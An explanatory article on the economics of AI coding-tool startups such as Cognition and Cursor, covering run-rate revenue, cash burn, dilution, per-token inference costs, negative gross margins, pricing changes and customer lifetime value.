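# Why AI coding-tool startups postpone profit: growth at a loss, venture funding and the eventual sale or listing

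## Losses, cash and outside money: the basic accounts

Startups that sell AI coding tools have grown faster than earlier software companies. They often spend more than they earn, yet investors have kept paying higher prices for their shares. Cognition, founded in January 2024 and known for its coding tool Devin, is a recent example. On December 3, 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion. Its run-rate revenue, meaning revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, had passed $1.4 billion. Months earlier, The Information had reported in *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* that the company was also using up a lot of cash.

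Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation* that the December round was Cognition's third of the year. Investors had valued the company at $26 billion in May and $48 billion in September. Dina (2026) reports in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn* that Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's spending, asked why the company needed $5 billion while the latest talks were under way. Answering his question requires some basic accounting.

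An AI coding tool writes software using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code. Early tools completed the line a programmer was typing. Newer ones, called agents, take an instruction such as "fix this bug", read the project, change the files, run the tests and return the result. Besides Cognition, the sellers include Cursor, which SpaceX bought for $60 billion in August 2026, and the smaller Factory. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell coding tools. They are model makers, meaning they train AI models and sell access to them, so a coding startup may buy its main input from a competitor.

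Much of the startups' money comes from venture funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares in young companies. A fund usually lasts about ten years and must return cash to its investors. Because shares in a private company are hard to sell, the fund depends on an exit, an event that turns the shares into cash or tradable stock. This is usually a sale of the company or a public listing.

### From revenue to runway

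A hypothetical company sells coding subscriptions and has revenue of $100 million for the year. Revenue is what a company earns by delivering its service, regardless of when the customer pays. A customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription adds $100 to revenue each month.

Serving those customers costs the company 70, most of it inference cost, the cost of running an AI model to answer users' requests. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), calls such direct costs "cost of goods sold" in its glossary. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, here 30%. It is negative when serving customers costs more than they pay, a particular danger for coding tools. The company spends another 90 on research, sales and administration, which brings its operating costs to 160. Its operating loss, the amount by which these costs exceed revenue, is 60.

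The bank balance falls by less than that, because customers also pay 20 in advance during the year for service that the company will deliver next year. The company has the cash now but will record it as revenue only when it delivers the service. Its cash burn, the net cash it uses up before any new fundraising, is therefore 40. If it has 80 left at the end of the year, its runway (cash in hand divided by cash burn) is two years.

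The cash lasts two years only if customers' advance payments grow by another 20 every year, which keeps burn at 40. The loss is 60 however customers pay, but burn changes. If customers only renew what they prepaid last time, the company burns the full 60 and its 80 of cash lasts sixteen months. If they switch to paying month by month, the company must also deliver service they have already paid for, so burn rises to 80 and the cash lasts a year.

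Private companies seldom publish any of this. They announce run-rate revenue, which is higher than actual revenue whenever sales are growing. Companies typically multiply the most recent month's revenue by twelve, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains, but they can choose their own method. Anthropic reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews got that formula from an unnamed source, and Willison (2026) later quoted it. Cognition gave no definition in its December announcement.

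The gap can be large. Cognition's run-rate was $37 million in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation*. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) put it at $492 million a year later, and its *Do it all with Devin* (2026) put it at almost $900 million in early September. It crossed $1 billion on September 25, according to Cognition (2026). A smooth curve through these points and the December figure gives revenue of very roughly $600 million for the twelve months to December 2026, less than half of the $1.4 billion. The comparison is firmer for Anthropic, which announced run-rate revenue above $47 billion in May 2026 and had actual revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of the year.

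Run-rate is still useful as the quickest measure of how large a fast-growing company has become, but it leaves out every cost. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* treats a later Anthropic run-rate of $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month, as a projection and notes that investors still lacked audited earnings, gross margin and cash flow, among other things.

### Using money and obtaining it

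A loss is a way of using money. Fundraising is a way of obtaining it. Growth at a loss means deliberately spending more than the company earns in order to raise revenue faster. External fundraising means bringing in cash by selling shares or borrowing, as opposed to earning it from customers. Startups so often do both together that people talk about them as one thing, but accountants keep them on separate lines of the cash flow statement:

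change in cash = cash from operations + cash from investing + cash from financing

Operations covers what customers pay the company, less what it pays its staff and suppliers. Investing covers buying and selling long-lived assets such as servers or other businesses. Financing covers money from shareholders and lenders, and what the company pays back to them.

Now let the invented company sell 200 of new shares on the last day of its year.

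| | Profit or loss | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +100 | +100 |
| Running costs | −160 | −160 |
| Customers' payments for next year | 0 | +20 |
| Result before fundraising | −60 | −40 |
| Sale of new shares | 0 | +200 |
| Result after fundraising | −60 | +160 |

The funding round raises the company's cash from 80 to 280, but its losses to date stay the same. The bookkeeper adds 200 to cash and 200 to shareholders' equity, the owners' stake in the company, and the income statement does not change. The round can add to profit only through the interest the cash earns in the bank, about 8 a year on 200 at 4%.

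At the old burn of 40, the 280 would last seven years. But companies rarely raise money to stay the same size. If this one hires more engineers, cuts its prices and lets burn rise to 140, its runway is two years again, though both the business and the loss are bigger. The new money let the company afford the larger loss, though it did not cause it in any accounting sense.

Investment also makes a company's loss differ from the cash it uses. If the company buys servers for 30 and expects to use them for three years, it pays the full 30 at once but records a cost of 10 a year in its accounts. A company that builds its own computing capacity can therefore report a profit and still run short of cash.

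Raising the $200 million dilutes the existing owners, meaning that their percentage of the company falls because it issues new shares. Say the company has 900 million shares and investors agree to pay $2 for each new one. The old shares are then worth $1,800 million, the pre-money valuation. The company issues 100 million new shares for $200 million, which brings its value to $2,000 million, the post-money valuation. The new investors own 10%, and a founder who held half the company now holds 45%. The founder's stake is worth $900 million before and after, so dilution at a fair price doesn't reduce its value on the day, but the existing owners give up a tenth of whatever the company is worth later.

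Cognition's $78 billion valuation includes the new money, Stanciuc reports, so $3 billion bought a little under 4% of the company. If the valuations in May and September also included the new money, the three rounds of 2026 brought in at least $6 billion for about 11% of the company. Raising $6 billion in May, at that month's $26 billion valuation, would have meant selling 23%. This is one reason founders raise money in steps while the price is rising. If the price falls, raising the same amount means selling a larger share. For example, if the invented company next has to sell shares worth 200 at a post-money value of 1,000, it gives up 20%.

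Some share sales bring a company no cash. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to list its shares, covers both new shares sold by the company and existing shares sold by their holders. Anthropic receives nothing from the sale of existing shares, so a high price for them benefits the sellers but does not extend the company's runway.

### Losing money and needing money

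A company can make a loss without needing outside money if its customers pay in advance. The invented company might have a rival with the same revenue of 100 and the same costs of 160 that sells only annual contracts and collects the full price on signing. The rival is growing fast, and by the end of the year it has taken in 90 for service it has yet to deliver. It has lost 60, but its cash has gone up by 30 because its customers are financing the loss. This lasts only while new contracts come in faster than old ones run down. When growth stops, so does the extra cash, and the company still has to pay for the computing it has promised.

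Anthropic is closer to the opposite case, a business that earns money and raises more anyway. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but almost all of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Without this and several other items, Anthropic had adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The adjusted figure is generous because it also leaves out staff pay in shares, which uses no cash but dilutes the other owners.

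The cash figures are less open to dispute. Operations brought in $3.93 billion over the six months and capital spending took $482 million, which left about $3.45 billion. Anthropic nevertheless raised $65 billion in late May. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion in total by the end of October and still held $131 billion. It needs the money for future commitments. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, 70% of which bind Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A profitable half-year does not cover commitments that large, and revenue may not grow fast enough to cover them.

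Before its share sale, the invented company is what people usually mean by a loss-making startup. It has 80 in the bank and burns 40 a year, so within two years it must raise money, find a buyer or cut its costs until customers' payments cover them. It has to start early, because investors can see how long its cash will last, and a company with three months left must take whatever terms it can get.

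Cognition's December announcement gives no figure for profit or cash burn. The company raised over $3 billion in its May and September rounds together, and the same rough revenue curve as before puts its revenue from late May to early December at around $450 million. To use up the $3 billion by December, it would have had to spend more than seven times its revenue, so it most likely still had a good part of the money when it raised again. The answer to Zitron may therefore be that Cognition did not need the cash yet. Investors were offering it in exchange for less than 4% of the company, and taking it meant Cognition could go longer before it had to raise more.

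### The price of each source

When a company spends more than it earns, its customers, suppliers, lenders and shareholders can all cover the gap, but they ask for different things in return.

| Source | Interest | Ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer prepayment | None, though customers often expect a discount | None | The company must deliver what it has sold |
| Supplier credit | Usually none if the company pays on time | None | The supplier can shorten its terms or stop supplying |
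| Debt | Interest, plus repayment on an agreed date | None, unless the loan converts into shares | The lender can set conditions |
| New shares | None, and no repayment date | A permanent part of the company | Votes, and often board seats or vetoes |

Customer prepayment is the cheapest source of funding, but its size depends on how much customers will buy in advance. A customer on a monthly plan pays at most a few weeks ahead. Supplier credit, which accountants record as accounts payable, is also cheap and short-term. It carries a particular risk for a coding startup, because the largest supplier may be a model maker with a competing product.

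Borrowing doesn't dilute the owners' shares, and it is often the sensible choice for a company with steady cash flow. But a company that burns cash can pay interest only from money it has borrowed or raised. Suppose a lender offers the invented company 200 for five years at 12% a year, compounded annually, with all the interest due at the end. After five years the company owes about 352, whether or not its product has succeeded.

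The cost of selling shares depends on how the company does. The investors who paid 200 for 10% have no claim to repayment if it fails. If it grows to be worth 10,000, their stake is worth 1,000, ignoring later dilution, and the founders would have done far better with the loan. The two cost the same at a final value of 3,520. Selling shares therefore costs a lot if the company does very well and little if it does badly, so a founder who cannot predict the outcome has good reason to prefer it to a loan.

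Investors know this and ask for protection. They commonly buy preferred stock, which according to the SEC can come with the right to elect directors or approve major transactions. It can also carry a liquidation preference, the right to be paid back before ordinary shareholders when someone buys the company. Founders in a strong position can sell ownership and keep control. In Anthropic's planned structure, the seven co-founders hold a single special share through their own company. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on the profits. A separate class of stock, held mainly by business partners, has the same economic rights as the ordinary shares but almost no votes.

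None of these sources is income. Of the 60 that the invented company lost, customers advanced 20 and earlier investors paid the other 40. The customers will get their 20 back in service, but the investors will recover their 40 only if the spending eventually brings in more cash than it used up, or if someone else buys their shares before it is clear whether it will. The income statement is little help in judging this, because accountants generally book research and selling costs in the year the company incurs them, whether the customers gained stay for ten years or leave after a month. The same loss of 60 can be the cost of building a valuable business or a discount for customers at the investors' expense.

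## What a coding subscription costs to serve

Whether a coding startup can grow out of its losses depends largely on its gross margin. The invented company has a margin of 30% and other costs of 90. If those costs stayed fixed, it would need revenue of 300 to break even. With a margin of 75% it would need only 120. With a negative margin it would never break even, because a typical new customer would add to the loss.

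### From a request to a bill

A language model handles text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. A startup whose coding tool uses another company's model pays for the input tokens it sends and, at a higher rate, for the output tokens it gets back. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, sells the coding tool Copilot. Its *Usage-based billing for individuals* adds a third category, cached tokens, for text that the model stores or reuses.

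Suppose a supplier charges $3 for a million input tokens and $15 for a million output tokens. A developer asks a question about a project. The tool sends 20,000 tokens of code and instructions, the model answers in 500, and the supplier charges just under 7 cents.

The same developer then tells an agent to fix a bug. Each step the agent takes, from opening a file to rerunning the tests, needs another call to the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the tool resends the whole history every time. If the job takes 30 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the first call carries 20,000 tokens and the last carries 78,000. The 30 calls use 1.47 million input tokens and 15,000 output tokens in total, which cost $4.64. That is almost 70 times the cost of the simple question, which needed one call.

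In general, a job with *n* calls, a starting history of *C* tokens and *d* new tokens per call uses:

input tokens = *nC* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so a 60-call job needs more than three times the input of a 30-call job.

Caching makes long jobs much cheaper. If the supplier charges a tenth of the usual input price for text it has already processed, the 30-call job costs about 88 cents. But one such job every working day still costs about $19 a month, nearly all of a $20 subscription, and five a day cost $96.

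### Why resellers keep less

Companies that sell ordinary software by subscription routinely have gross margins of 70% to 80%, according to *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025). They write the program once, and each additional customer adds only a little server time, storage and support. After paying to serve a customer with a $20 subscription, they have $14 to $16 left for other expenses.

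A company that resells model access pays its supplier every time a customer uses the product. To keep 75% of what it charges for tokens, it would have to sell them at four times what it pays. That is difficult when suppliers publish their prices and some sell their own coding tools. The startup can charge extra for its editor or for the security controls that large companies want, and it may negotiate a discount from its supplier, but its largest cost still rises with use.

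Even a company that runs its own models may have a gross margin well below 70%. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and direct costs of $7.5 billion, according to accounts that Zitron and the Financial Times obtained and Fortune (2026) summarized. That is a gross margin of about 43% for the whole company, including ChatGPT.

### Who pays for heavy use

Coding-tool companies have sold three main kinds of plan, which differ in who pays when a task needs far more tokens than usual.

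| Plan | What the customer pays | Who pays for an unusually long task |
|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly plan | A fixed fee | The seller |
| Request limit | A fixed fee for a set number of requests | The seller, because a long request counts the same as a short one |
| Usage billing | A fee that includes an allowance, then a charge for further tokens | The customer, once the allowance runs out |

A flat-rate plan works if light users subsidize heavy ones, as at a gym. But a gym member can only exercise for so many hours, while a developer can leave several agents running all day.

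A hypothetical tool with a hundred users who each pay $20 a month has monthly revenue of $2,000. Ninety of the users cost $8 each to serve, or $720 in total, and the other ten cost $150 each, or $1,500. Direct costs are therefore $2,220, and the gross margin is minus 11%. The ten expensive users account for about two-thirds of the cost, and without them the margin would be 60%.

At these costs, the plan loses money once heavy users make up more than about 8% of its users. If the number of heavy users rose from ten to twenty, direct costs would reach $3,640. That could easily happen, since a flat price appeals most to people who expect to use the tool most.

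The seller can move some of the work to a cheaper model. If half the usage goes to a model at a fifth of the price, costs fall to $1,332 and the margin becomes 33%, as long as customers accept the cheaper model and don't increase their usage. The seller can also limit the usage included in each subscription to, say, $20 and charge customers at cost for anything beyond that.

| | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
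|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plan | $2,000 | $2,220 | −$220 | −11% |
| Flat plan, half the usage on a cheaper model | $2,000 | $1,332 | $668 | 33% |
| Usage billing, heavy users stay | $3,300 | $2,220 | $1,080 | 33% |
| Usage billing, heavy users leave | $1,800 | $720 | $1,080 | 60% |

Under usage billing, gross profit is $1,080 with or without the heavy users, because they pay exactly what it costs to serve them. Revenue, however, is $3,300 with them and $1,800 without them. A startup that resells tokens at cost can therefore report very fast growth in run-rate revenue that adds nothing to its profit.

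### Cursor and Copilot change their prices

Cursor went through this in June 2025. Its $20 Pro plan had allowed 500 requests a month, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, according to the company's explanation quoted by Willison (2025) in *Cursor*. A customer who used only Sonnet therefore got 250 requests at 8 cents each. Cursor said most users' costs had stayed fairly steady, but the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. If a simple request cost Cursor 4 cents, it made 4 cents on each, but a customer who made 250 hard requests at 40 cents each would have cost it $100 a month.

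On June 16 Cursor replaced the request limit with at least $20 of model usage a month at API prices, the per-token rates that suppliers charge software developers. Customers also got unlimited use of "Auto", a setting in which the tool picks the model, according to Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*. The flat subscription fee still covers Auto, but Cursor can control what it costs by picking cheaper models. Cursor explained in a later post that customers who wanted more of a particular model could buy it at cost.

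Many customers, used to being stopped at 500 requests, ran up large bills. Cursor apologized and offered to refund unexpected charges made between June 16 and July 4. Willison guessed that the company had been losing money on skilled users who got a lot of work out of each request, and suggested that venture-funded token subsidies might be ending.

Cursor could still lose money under the new prices. It also introduced an Ultra plan at $200 a month with 20 times the usage of Pro. Pro included $20 of usage at API prices, so Ultra included about $400. Cursor would lose money on a customer who used all of it unless it paid its suppliers less than half the published rate. Willison points out that Anthropic offered the same ratio on its own coding tool, Claude Code. But Cursor had to pay Anthropic for the use of its models, while Anthropic had to pay only for the computing.

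Copilot followed a year later, when GitHub (2026) announced in the spring of 2026 that all Copilot plans would move to usage billing. Under the old plans, which counted "premium requests", a quick question could cost a customer as much as several hours of work by an agent. GitHub had covered much of the rising inference cost itself and said that this was no longer sustainable. Usage billing took effect for every plan on June 1, with controls that let companies set a budget for each user (GitHub, 2026).

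GitHub kept its subscription prices and included credits of equal value. An individual on the $10 plan gets $10 of usage at published rates, and a company on the $39 Enterprise plan gets $39 for each user. Basic code completion doesn't use credits. For June, July and August, GitHub gave existing Enterprise customers $70 of credits for each $39 subscription, so it was still subsidizing use by up to $31 a user at published rates. Customers on annual individual plans kept the old system until their plans expired, though with higher charges for some models.

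When a subscription includes credits worth its full price, the seller earns a gross profit only if customers leave credits unused or the published rate exceeds the seller's own cost. GitHub now lets a business pool its credits, so heavy users can draw on credits their colleagues don't use. This benefits the customer but leaves GitHub with fewer unused credits to profit from.

### Cursor's gross margin

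Two months after Cursor changed its prices, Dotan reported that the company's gross margin was still negative overall, though it varied from week to week. The largest losses came from a group of individual developers whose heavy use ran up Cursor's bills with Anthropic. Large companies were much better customers because they paid both per seat and for what they used.

The losses at that point were probably moderate. One of Dotan's sources said Cursor was burning single digits a month, presumably in millions of dollars. Run-rate revenue had passed $500 million, or about $42 million a month. Unless advance payments from customers were offsetting a larger loss, gross margin can't have been much worse than minus 24%.

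Cursor's gross margin was about that low the following winter. The Information put it at minus 23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, so the company spent $123 to serve customers for every $100 of revenue. Annualized revenue had reached $1 billion in November. At that revenue and margin, Cursor would lose about $58 million a quarter before paying for research, sales or administration.

The Information reported that Cursor's gross margin had recently turned positive by late April. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, also puts it slightly above zero that month in its profile *Cursor*. The company was making money on large customers but not on individual developers. Sacra estimates that large corporate buyers account for about 60% of revenue. If Cursor's gross margin on that 60% were 20%, for example, its margin on the rest would have to be about minus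 30% for the overall margin to be near zero.

In June, a later Sacra article, Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, still gave a margin of about minus 20%. The figure is undated and close to the one for the January quarter, so it is probably an old number that Sacra had not updated. The margin could have fallen again, but no other evidence suggests that it did. It was therefore clearly negative up to January and most likely just above zero by April.

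Cursor's margin is harder to work out from later results because Cursor is now part of SpaceX. According to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes rent from Anthropic and Google for computing capacity.

### What Composer changed

Sacra attributes the improvement by April to Cursor's own Composer models and to sending work to cheaper models. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

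Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff at an urgent meeting in January 2026 that the company had to build its own models, according to *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Cursor saved the cost of training a model from scratch by building Composer on Kimi, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released for others to use and adapt. Cursor said that more than 85% of the work on Composer 2.5, which came out in May, was its own.

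Sacra reports that the standard version of Composer 2 costs customers $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A faster version costs three times as much. The standard prices are a sixth of those in the bug-fixing example, so the 30-call job would cost 77 cents instead of $4.64 before any caching discount. These are selling prices, and Cursor's cost of running the model could be higher or lower.

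To raise its margin from minus 23% to zero, Cursor had to cut its direct costs by 19% relative to revenue. Moving less than a quarter of its usage to a model at a fifth of the price would have been enough. More sales to large companies would also have helped.

Gross margin overstates the benefit of an in-house model because companies usually count training as research rather than as a direct cost. When Cursor replaces a supplier's model with its own, its gross margin rises at once, but its operating loss shrinks only if it saves more on inference than it spends on training.

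Whether training a model in-house pays off depends heavily on the number of users. In the example with a hundred users, the cheaper model saved $888 a month, or about $107 a year for each user. A company that spent $100 million a year on training would need close to a million users to earn that back. At 100,000 users, it would save only about $11 million a year. Training costs can also keep rising, since customers compare the in-house model with the best ones on the market. According to Sacra, Cursor scaled up one stage of training more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5, then added another stage for Composer 2.

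### Free use as a marketing cost

A company can also raise its gross margin without saving any money, by booking part of its inference cost as marketing instead of as a direct cost of serving customers. Some startups do this. The Information gives Cursor as an example but doesn't say how much it books this way.

Suppose free-plan users account for 20 of the invented company's direct costs, and its accountants move this 20 to marketing.

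| | All inference as direct cost | Free use as marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Direct costs | 70 | 50 |
| Gross margin | 30% | 50% |
| Other costs | 90 | 110 |
| Operating loss | 60 | 60 |

The company loses the same 60 and pays its supplier the same bill, but its gross margin goes from 30% to 50%.

There is a reasonable case for this. The company serves free users in the hope that some will subscribe, and if it stopped looking for new customers, it could eliminate the cost by closing the free plan. The second column may be more useful to an investor who wants to know whether paying customers are profitable.

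The argument for counting free use as marketing is much weaker for paying customers who use more than they pay for. If a company classified the extra cost of a $20 subscriber who uses $150 of service as marketing, its gross margin would no longer show the loss on that customer. Free plans can also be a permanent cost if competitors offer them and a company can't attract customers without one. An investor comparing two coding startups therefore needs to know how each one classifies the cost of free use. Cursor's margin of just above zero might be slightly negative under a stricter definition.

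### Margins at Replit and Lovable

Like Cursor, Replit has had thin margins. Its gross margin was minus 14% in April 2025 and 23% in July, according to Sacra's *Replit Margin Volatility from LLMs*. Replit's agent builds applications that the company can then host, and Sacra attributes the rise to customers who moved from generating code to running finished applications. They paid Replit for storage, user logins and similar services, which have higher margins than model access.

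Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms* cites The Information for margins of around 23% at Replit and 35% at Lovable, a Swedish company whose customers build applications by describing them. Sacra suggests that the gap exists because Replit combines coding, hosting and collaboration, while Lovable concentrates on a narrower task. Replit has since gone after larger customers, and Sacra's *Replit passes $500M/year* (2026) associates that business with gross margins of about 85%. Replit hopes to move toward this ordinary software model, but its overall margin could be far lower.

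Staff size is a poor guide to what a coding subscription costs to serve. Lovable reported run-rate revenue of $500 million with 146 employees (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*), or about $3.4 million per employee. At an ordinary software company, that would suggest very large profits. But if Lovable's gross margin were still 35%, it would be spending about $325 million a year on direct costs, or $2.2 million per employee.

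### Cheaper models and longer tasks

The best argument for accepting poor margins is that models are getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has been falling about 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month. At that pace, the user who costs $150 a month today would cost less than $12 a month a year from now and be profitable on a $20 plan.

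This would happen only if the user kept doing the same work with a model no better than today's. Developers often want the newest model, and they give it longer tasks. GitHub said that long agent sessions with the latest models were becoming the normal way to use Copilot, and Cursor gave similar reasons for its 2025 price change. Both companies were defending unpopular price changes, and neither gave the average number of tokens per task. But their explanation fits how agents work, since the history that the tool resends gets longer with every step.

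The cost of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. Suppose that a year from now, half of a tool's usage has moved to a new model that costs as much as today's best, and the other half stays at today's level of ability for a thirteenth of the price. The average price per token falls by 46%. But if the average task also needs twice as many tokens, it costs 8% more.

Cursor's gross margin was negative in August 2025 and still negative in the quarter to January 2026. It improved once the company moved more of its work to cheaper models, which suggests that falling prices alone were not enough.

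Cheaper tokens benefit the seller on a flat plan, because the customer pays the same while the cost of serving them falls. With a $20 allowance, though, a customer who uses all of it still uses $20 worth when tokens get cheaper, and gets more work done. By moving to usage billing, Cursor and GitHub protected themselves against longer tasks but gave customers much of the benefit of falling prices. Cursor sets Composer's price itself, however, so if the model becomes cheaper to run, Cursor can keep the difference until a competitor charges less.

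## What the losses are meant to buy

A company can afford to lose money on a customer now if the customer brings in more than that later. A coding startup therefore has to keep its customers until lower costs or higher prices make them profitable, and then stop competitors from taking that profit.

### What a customer is worth

Customer acquisition cost is what a company spends to win a customer. At most software companies, this money goes largely to advertising and sales staff. But Cursor spent almost nothing on outside marketing in 2024 and spread mostly by word of mouth, according to *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?* (Au-Yeung, 2025). For a company like that, the main cost of winning customers may be the usage it sells them at a loss.

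Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period, here a month. Lifetime value is what the company expects a customer to contribute before leaving, after the direct cost of serving them. If contribution and churn stay constant:

lifetime value = monthly contribution ÷ monthly churn

Suppose a company loses $300 on a customer early on, and the customer then contributes $10 a month. At 2% monthly churn, the average customer stays 50 months and contributes $500, so the company gains $200. At 5% churn, the average customer stays 20 months and contributes $200, so the company loses $100. The company breaks even at about 3.3% churn.

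Payback time is how long the company takes to recover the cost of acquiring a customer. It is 30 months for a customer who stays, but longer for a group of new customers because some leave early. At 2% monthly churn, the company takes nearly four years to recover what it spent acquiring the group, and at 5% it never recovers the full amount.

These sums treat a dollar in four years as equal to a dollar today. Investors value the later dollar less because they could have invested the money elsewhere in the meantime. Discounting corrects for this by reducing the value of later payments. In this example, that means adding a monthly discount rate to the churn rate before dividing.

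| Monthly churn | No discounting | 1% a month (about 13% a year) | 2% a month (about 27% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500 | $333 | $250 |
| 3.3% | $300 | $231 | $188 |
| 5% | $200 | $167 | $143 |

Even with 2% churn, spending $300 on these customers earns a return of about 17%, too little for an investor who wants 27% a year.

Growth also makes it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one. If the company signs up 10,000 customers a month, its early losses on them come to $3 million a month. After a year it has about 108,000 customers if churn is 2% and 92,000 if churn is 5%, and either way it is losing roughly $2 million a month. With 2% churn, it needs about $56 million in total before it starts making a monthly profit in the fourth year, but with 5% churn its monthly loss never falls below $1 million.

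AI coding tools are too new to show whether customers will stay for 50 months. Cursor went on sale in March 2023, so even its first customers have not yet had that long. Anthropic's Claude Code came out as a research preview in February 2025.

The calculation looks better when a developer brings in an employer. Barry McCardel, who runs the data-analytics startup Hex, told Au-Yeung that he bought a company account after enough of his developers had signed up on their own. He pays roughly $40,000 a year for 70 people. If Cursor kept 20% of that, the contract would contribute $8,000 a year, enough to cover a $300 loss on each of 26 individual developers. This may be Cursor's most sensible reason to lose money on individuals, but the strategy works only if employers keep the tool their developers chose.

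Companies often report net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. It can be high even when many customers have left. If ten customers spend $100 each, then four leave and the other six raise their spending to $1,500 each, net revenue retention is 900%. Anthropic's is also about 900%, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, attributes that figure to customers who started small.

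Existing users seem to be doing more with their tools. Cursor reports that AI edits per developer nearly tripled from their level in early January. More use raises a customer's lifetime value if the customer pays for the extra use, and lowers it on a flat plan.

### Switching costs

A switching cost is what a customer gives up by changing supplier, such as the time to learn a new product or the trouble of moving data. In work from the 1980s onward, the economist Paul Klemperer showed how switching costs can make early losses rational. Sellers cut prices to attract new customers and later charge them more, which they can do up to a rival's price plus the switching cost.

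However, switching costs don't guarantee a good return. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, that competing sellers may give up the later profit in advance to win customers. If several startups know that a customer will be worth $500, each will accept a loss of almost $500 to win that customer. Early market share leads to later profit only if switching costs stay high and the company spent less to win its customers than they turn out to be worth. Winning customers for less than their worth is easiest for a company that starts before its competitors.

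Cursor started early, but its customers can leave easily because their code sits in ordinary files that any coding tool can open. Suppose changing tools takes a developer half a day, worth $400 to the employer. If Cursor charges $50 a month more than an equally good rival, the switch pays for itself in eight months. A developer who already uses both tools can switch at once.

Many developers use more than one coding tool. In a 2026 survey by The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, 75% of respondents at small startups used Claude Code and 42% used Cursor, according to COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot*. At least 17% must therefore have used both. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on the same two tools, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*.

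Companies have also changed tools quickly. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that they moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of Copilot and Cursor. By July, higher prices at Cursor were sending more large customers to Claude Code, according to *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026). This is a bad sign for the strategy of growing at a loss, which relies on charging existing customers more later to recover the early losses.

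Large companies are slower to switch tools. In the same survey, 56% of respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees used Copilot, which COR Summit attributes to slow purchasing and existing contracts with GitHub. An approved supplier can keep that status for years, but a contract with usage billing may not oblige the customer to spend much.

Anthropic's accounts show that customers have promised little of this spending in advance. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Sacra. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the contracts covered less than three months of sales at that rate. Lorica adds that many large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end.

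### Learning by doing

A company may also sell below cost because each sale teaches it how to serve the next customer more cheaply. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan (1994) studied this in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*. In their model, two companies compete for one buyer after another, and each sale lowers the winner's future costs. A company that wins a sale also keeps its rival from learning. The lowest price worth charging is therefore:

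cost today − (future profit after winning the sale − future profit after losing it)

If serving a customer costs $45 and winning the sale adds $25 to future profit, the company can sensibly charge $20. Under some conditions, the leader becomes increasingly likely to win the next sale. But it loses this advantage once the follower has learned as much, so winning market share early is profitable only if the company keeps what it learns to itself and earns enough before others catch up.

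Coding startups learn things from their customers that reduce costs, such as which tasks a cheap model can handle and how much of a project the model needs to see. But most of the fall in the price of a given level of ability comes from better models and chips, and a new competitor can buy access to the same cheap model on its first day, before it has any subscribers.

### Scale and networks

Large buyers often pay less per unit. For a coding startup, a volume discount turns early market share into profit only if smaller competitors can't get the same discount and the supplier doesn't withdraw it. According to 鲍, an employee who knew the figures said that Cursor had accounted for around 40% to 50% of revenue at Anthropic, one of its suppliers, in its early days. Even so, Cursor's gross margin was negative in January 2026.

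Scale can raise costs when computing capacity is short. In early 2025, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, Lorica reports. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Scale helps more with the fixed cost of training a model.

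A product has network effects if each user benefits when other people use it too, as with a telephone. A company with an early lead can keep its customers even if a rival's product is somewhat better, because nobody wants to leave first. This only works if users can't easily reach the same network through another product.

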